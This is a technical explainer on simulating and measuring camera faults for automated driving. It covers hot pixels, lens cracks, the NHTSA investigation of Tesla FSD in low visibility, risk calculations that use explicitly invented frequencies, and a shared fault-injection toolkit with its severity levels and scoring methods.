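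Radiation can permanently change how a pixel responds to light. The resulting hot pixel gets brighter with longer exposure and higher sensitivity, so it may be obvious in the dark and barely visible in daylight. According to the study, pixels that are always fully black or fully white are probably much rarer than older reports suggest, because observers often mistook hot pixels for them. A black dot that looks the same in every picture is therefore a poor model of the usual defect.

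The effect of damage also depends on the sensor type. A CCD sensor moves the charge from each pixel across the chip to be read in series, so one damaged pixel can leave a trail that runs to the edge of the picture. A CMOS sensor reads a row or column in parallel, so damaged pixels leave no such trail. Faults in the readout electronics can black out or saturate whole lines in either type. Some CCD designs can lose only rows or only columns, while CMOS sensors can lose both.

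| Fault | Settings for each affected image |
|---|---|
| Broken pixels | 10 to 150 pixels, brightness 0 to 255 |
| Trails from broken pixels, CCD only | Brightness 0 to 65, all in the same direction |
| Broken lines | 1 to 5 lines, fully black or fully white |
| Dust on the optics | 30 to 100 grains, each darkening its centre by 100 to 200 steps, with a variance of 3 to 6 |

The study also includes blur, stray light and darkening towards the edges of the picture. It adds all of these faults to the finished image, but imitates demosaicing for the broken pixels by giving each of the four neighbours a value halfway between the broken pixel and the working pixel on its other side. In the grey patch this would give 177.5, which is twice as far above the patch's original value as the 138.75 calculated for a green photosite.

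The simulated dust grains are soft dark spots. If their variance is in square pixels, each is about 7 to 10 pixels across, and 100 of them cover less than 1% of the picture. A real grain on the front of a lens is far out of focus and would normally cast a larger, fainter shadow. The dust model leaves out this blurring, although the crack simulation includes it.

Gallon and colleagues say they chose the numbers of broken pixels and lines to give a learning program enough examples, without estimating how many a mission would have. That suits training data, but it means the dataset can't be used to estimate how likely a fault is. It also can't be used to estimate how much harm a fault does, because they didn't test a navigation network or any other learned module on the images. They provide masks of the damaged areas, so others can train a network to detect the faults.

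The comet images are also unrelated to one another, so a detector trained on them can't learn that a real broken pixel stays in the same place from one image to the next. Sarkar and colleagues used that fact to find bad pixels. When they averaged their network's confidence over nine images instead of using one, it detected about 20% more of them on a small dataset.

### How often cameras fail in use

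Hot pixels are the fault with the best measurements, although these come from ordinary photographic cameras. Dudas, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Identification of in-field defect development in digital image sensors*, found defects that had developed in use in four of five high-end cameras. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, fitted a formula for CMOS sensors in which the number of new defects per square millimetre is proportional to

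$$S^{-3.07} \times I^{0.5}$$

where $S$ is the width of a pixel and $I$ the sensitivity setting, which photographers call the ISO value. Halving the pixel width makes defects about 8.4 times as frequent for the same area. Four times as many pixels fit into that area, so each pixel is about twice as likely to fail.

*Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage* (Chapman, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a 20-megapixel camera at ISO 6400 may develop 128 hot pixels in 1.4 years. There is then a 4% chance that two of them lie within the same 5-by-5-pixel square, where their effects can combine. At this rate, the camera would take about 235 years to reach the share of dead pixels in the harshest Florence detector test, about 0.1%. Car cameras often have smaller pixels and get hotter, so they may deteriorate faster. But they would have to develop defects more than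 ten times as fast as estimated for such damage to become likely within a car's lifetime.

The most relevant evidence for cameras on the road comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD), which requires a supervising driver and observes the road with cameras alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began the investigation in October 2024, after a car using FSD killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

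Tesla's FSD should detect when its cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla changed the warning system after the fatal crash, but the change would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

The reports differ on the number of injury crashes. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), which draws on Reuters, counts two besides the fatal crash and mentions six more cases under review. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relays a report of only one. It adds that NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in July 2026, including one about an internal document on radar, so the investigation was still open then.

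The investigation gives good reason to test glare, fog and dust, and whether the system notices them, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles come to about three per million, but many of these vehicles may rarely use FSD, and the distance they drove with it in poor visibility is missing. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. All the conditions lie outside the camera, so the cases provide no information about cracked lenses or dead pixels.

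Recalls have a similar limitation. In *Jaguar recalls over 93K Range Rovers due to water pooling*, Miller (2026) reports a recall of model year 2022 to 2026 vehicles because of water around the rear-view camera. Drivers use that camera to see behind the car, and the recall doesn't concern automated driving. The 93,000 figure also counts the vehicles the company has to check or repair, not the cameras that failed.

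### From failure rate to risk

To estimate the risk on the road, one has to multiply the failure rate from an injection experiment by the fault's frequency. If $q_f$ is the share of drives with fault $f$, $h_f$ the chance of a collision on such a drive and $h_0$ the chance without any fault, the additional risk per drive is

$$R = \sum_f q_f\,(h_f - h_0)$$

as long as two faults rarely occur together. The table applies this to three faults from the Florence simulator, where 4 of 150 golden runs ended in a collision. The frequencies are invented for illustration.

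| Fault | Collisions in 150 runs | Additional collisions per run | Assumed frequency | Additional collisions per million drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 141 | 91% | 1 in 1,000,000 drives | 0.9 |
| Blur | 85 | 54% | 1 in 1,000 drives | 540 |
| Banding | 6 | 1.3% | 1 in 100 drives | 133 |

At these frequencies, the most dangerous fault contributes the least risk. The result for banding is also very uncertain, because the 95% interval for additional collisions runs from zero to roughly 540 per million drives. Common, mild faults therefore need many more test runs than rare, severe ones, whose effects are easy to show.

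The share of time a camera spends with a lasting fault depends on how quickly the fault is repaired, as well as how often it occurs. A lens that cracks once in ten years and stays in use for a month after cracking is cracked for 1/120 of the time, or 0.8%. By comparison, a camera that records ten frames per second and loses one per hour of driving lacks a current image for only 0.003% of the time. A system that detects the crack and flags it for repair reduces the risk by getting the lens fixed sooner, even if the network drives no better with a cracked lens.

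Experimenters need to measure the failure rate under the conditions in which the fault occurs. Raindrops on the lens usually come with a wet road and longer braking distances, and hot pixels are most visible at night, when pedestrians are already hard to detect. If an experimenter adds raindrops to images of a dry street at noon and multiplies the resulting collision rate by the frequency of rain, the estimated risk will probably be too low.

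## A shared fault library with 41 camera routines

Most groups that ran these experiments wrote their own code for rain, cracks and lost frames, so two results for "rain" can come from very different images. With their 2026 preprint, Possenti and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Milan released a toolkit that other testers can share. It has 94 routines that imitate sensor faults: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. A tester feeds in a clean recording and gets back a damaged copy with a label for each frame. The preprint doesn't measure how the damage affects a detector or a vehicle.

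### Five categories by root cause

The toolkit sorts faults by root cause and uses the same five categories for all three sensors. Possenti and colleagues call the last category "synergistic".

| Category | Camera routines | Example | Part affected | Visible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | Broken lens | Lens | Cracks that distort the view around them |
| Environmental | 13 | Dirt on the protective window | Lens | Semi-opaque spots |
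| Calibration | 4 | Wrong correction of lens distortion | ISP | Straight lines bulge outwards |
| Software | 6 | Data loss | Firmware | Lower half of the frame missing |
| Combined | 3 | Broken lens with condensation | Lens | Cracks in fogged glass |

Software faults include only errors in the sensor's own programs, such as its firmware and ISP, not mistakes by the neural network that processes the images.

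The same physical cause can produce faults in different categories. Heat causes a hardware fault if it impairs a camera's autofocus mechanism. If it gradually moves the camera out of alignment with the other sensors, the result is a calibration fault, because every part still works but the camera's stored position is wrong. Vibration counts as an environmental fault while it shakes the camera, and as a calibration fault if it leaves the camera permanently displaced.

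The distinction is useful because the categories call for different checks. Possenti and colleagues suggest comparing sensors with one another to find calibration faults, since each sensor seems to work properly on its own. For software faults, they suggest checking timestamps and the order of frames.

Faults with different root causes can look the same, however. Blur can come from an overheated autofocus or from a focal length that has drifted. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* therefore labels each fault with one of four sources, from the environment to data transfer, and one of eleven main visible effects, such as noise, blur and occlusion. With both labels, a tester can check whether a detector has trouble with all blur or only with blur from one source.

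The 41 routines also cover fewer than 41 different faults. The 15 hardware routines cover about ten, because brightness and electrical overload have three versions each and heat has two. Brightness failure, electrical overload and water in the housing each have a blackout version, and all three presumably produce a black frame. Averaging a detector's score over all 41 routines would then count the black frame three times.

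### From a clean recording to a labelled one

The toolkit schedules faults in bursts. The tester can list the bursts in a file or have the program place them at random. For random placement, the tester sets a maximum number of bursts, a range of lengths, a target share of faulty frames and a rule for choosing the severity. The program stops adding bursts when it reaches either the maximum number or the target share. In a one-minute recording at 10 frames per second, a target of 20% means 120 of the 600 frames. With bursts of 20 to 40 frames, that takes three to six bursts. If the tester allows only two, the program stops after at most 80 faulty frames, or 13%.

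The program applies at most one fault to each frame, so a tester can't put rain on a scratched lens by overlapping two bursts. Faults can be combined only if the library has a routine for that combination. The program also processes camera, lidar and radar data independently, so a tester would have to schedule matching bursts to simulate sleet on both the camera and the lidar.

Many routines use random numbers, for example to place a crack. A starting value, the seed, determines these numbers, so the same seed always produces the same crack. Faults that stay in place, such as cracks and dirt, keep one seed for the whole burst, while faults that change constantly get a new seed for every frame. Some routines, including the broken lens with condensation, have a fixed part and a changing part.

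If a crack drew a new seed for every frame, it would jump around the picture and cause scattered misses, which a tracker can fill, instead of the consecutive ones that a real crack can cause. In outline, the procedure is:

```
generator = random numbers from the master seed
bursts = the tester's list, or bursts placed at random
for each burst:
    burst_seed = next number from generator

for each frame t:
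    if no burst covers t:
        save frame t unchanged
    else:
        frame_seed = next number from generator
        source = frame t, or an earlier frame for timing faults
        damaged = routine(source, severity,
                          fixed parts use burst_seed,
                          changing parts use frame_seed)
        save damaged, with its fault, category, camera part,
            severity, burst, source frame and seeds
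```

Each burst has its own seed, so a recording with three bursts of the broken-lens fault contains three different cracks, with intact glass in between. This gives a fault detector varied examples to learn from. A tester can imitate one real crack by scheduling a single burst that lasts until the end of the drive.

Timing faults replace the current image with an earlier frame. A frozen camera repeats the last good frame before the burst. A delayed camera delivers images one, two, four or eight frames late, depending on the severity. With a four-frame delay that starts at frame 100, the network receives frames 98 and 99, then 96, 97, 98 and so on, so the scene jumps back by three frames, or 0.3 seconds. A slow connection would more likely deliver nothing new for 0.4 seconds and then continue with frame 100. The jump itself might affect the output of a network that uses past frames, so a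 tester should score the start of each delay burst separately.

### Reproducing the damaged data

Another group can use the labels and stored seeds to recreate any damaged frame from the clean recording. Repeating the run with the same master seed recreates every damaged frame. Groups can therefore share a short list of settings instead of thousands of images.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a benchmark of simulated disaster conditions for drone cameras, calculates each seed from the image's name, the type of damage, the severity and one overall seed, so anyone can recreate a single damaged image without repeating the run that produced it. It also records the code version with every result. The label fields that Possenti and colleagues list don't include the code version, but a tester should save it too, because the same seed will produce a different image if a later version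 draws cracks differently.

### What "severe" means

Faults that vary in strength have four levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. Possenti and colleagues based some lidar and radar levels on physical formulas, such as the one for how fog weakens a laser pulse. They set the remaining levels by judgement, so that the damage increases from one level to the next. They didn't calibrate any levels against measurements of damaged sensors.

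A "moderate" camera delay is two frames, or 0.2 seconds. In Weng and Yun's simulator tests, the driving network failed nearly every run at that delay, although its decisions were also less frequent. A tester who chose "moderate" for every fault might combine a nearly harmless blur with a delay that causes crashes.

The same problem arises between libraries. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy* compares two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, and their levels don't match. As a remedy, it measures how much each level changes the picture. One of its three measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

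$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared change in the pixel values. A lower PSNR means more damage. In the benchmark's results, the levels of a fault are often unevenly spaced, and for some faults the measured damage doesn't rise steadily from level to level.

The size of the pixel change doesn't show how hard a picture is for a network. Darkening every pixel by 20 steps gives an MSE of 400 and a PSNR of 22.1 decibels. An opaque patch that covers 4% of the picture and changes each pixel there by 100 steps gives the same MSE and PSNR, but the patch can hide a pedestrian.

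Vinaykumar and Kamasani found a real case of this. At the highest severity, their simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast almost equally, but the detector YOLOv11 still found 39% of the people in the smoke and only 6% of those in the dust. Stronger damage doesn't always do more harm either. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models, one type of blur lowered scores more at its lowest severity than at its highest.

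The severity of the top level is also a choice. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest of five corruption levels because it often hides the object the model should recognise. That is sensible for a photo classifier, since nobody could answer correctly. But a car still has to act when mud hides the road, so a driving test should keep such cases and score whether the car detects that its view is blocked.

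### What the examples show

Possenti and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit on Boreas, a dataset that Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022) recorded by driving mostly the same route in Toronto for a year. The Boreas car had one camera, a lidar and a radar. For the camera, Possenti and colleagues apply the routines at the severe level to a single frame, and they show no picture for three routines that depend on earlier frames. The damage is recognisable in the images, but how an image looks to a person is weak evidence of how a network would respond to it.

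The preprint describes the routines as stand-ins for visible symptoms, not physical simulations. They alter the finished colour picture, which makes them easy to use with other datasets but leaves out how light passes through a damaged lens and how the ISP processes bad sensor values. The toolkit draws dead pixels as small clusters to keep them visible in print, although real ones are usually isolated. Each combined fault joins entries from the list of single faults, and the preprint gives no recorded cases of these combinations.

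Possenti and colleagues conclude that results from the toolkit can indicate how sensitive a system is to a fault, but not how safe it is. They also say that a fault detector trained on the simulated damage still needs testing on real damaged data.

### What a tester still has to add

The first addition is a trained model, such as a pedestrian detector, with all its settings fixed before the test. One such setting is the confidence threshold above which a detector reports an object. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose this threshold once, on clean images. Choosing a new one for each fault would have made the detectors look better than they would be in use, because an operator can't readjust the threshold every time the weather changes.

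The toolkit's labels identify the damaged frames but not the pedestrians in them, so the test also needs object labels to score a detector against. Burnett and colleagues provide three-dimensional boxes around road users for 7,111 lidar frames, about 24 minutes of driving, and withhold the boxes for 16 of the 53 scenes. To score a camera detector, a tester would have to transfer the boxes to the camera images, leave out objects outside the camera's 81° view, and correct for the time difference between the two sensors' recordings.

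All of the boxes come from drives in sunny weather. Boreas also includes drives on the same route in real snow, which would be a good check on the simulated snow, but some of them would need labelling before detection scores could be compared. Position estimates are easier to compare, because Boreas includes the car's measured position in every weather. A program that detects camera faults can be tested with only the toolkit's own labels, which show when each fault starts and ends.

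The clean recording can serve as the golden run. The tester runs the same detector on both copies and compares them frame by frame. Vinaykumar and Kamasani report the loss as a share of the clean score:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{recall}_{\text{clean}} - \text{recall}_{\text{faulty}}}{\text{recall}_{\text{clean}}}$$

In the darkest simulated condition, with about 4.5% of the original light, the loss was 100% for all three detectors on both datasets. The detectors then found 2 of 759 people in 300 real night images, which supports the simulated result in a way that tests on simulated images alone could not. For a network that uses past frames, the comparison should include some frames after each burst, because the network may need time to recover.

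With these additions, a tester could measure how much detection worsens on recorded images. To find out whether the faults would make a car crash, the tester would have to run the routines in a driving simulator. That should be possible, since even the timing faults use only current and past frames.

Finally, the tester needs to know how often each fault occurs and how severe it usually is. The toolkit's schedule doesn't provide this, because the tester chooses the share of faulty frames. The table uses invented losses for two detectors to show why the mix of severities matters.

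| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, detector A | 2% | 5% | 20% | 60% | |
| Loss, detector B | 8% | 9% | 10% | 12% | |
| Equal mix | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | A: 21.8%, B: 9.8% |
| Mostly mild mix | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% | A: 5.2%, B: 8.4% |

Detector B is better if all four levels are equally common, and detector A is better if most faults are mild. *RobustCLEVR* (2023) found a similar effect in older models that divide a picture into objects. When it replaced an even mix of severities with a mostly mild one, both the models' scores and the differences between them changed.
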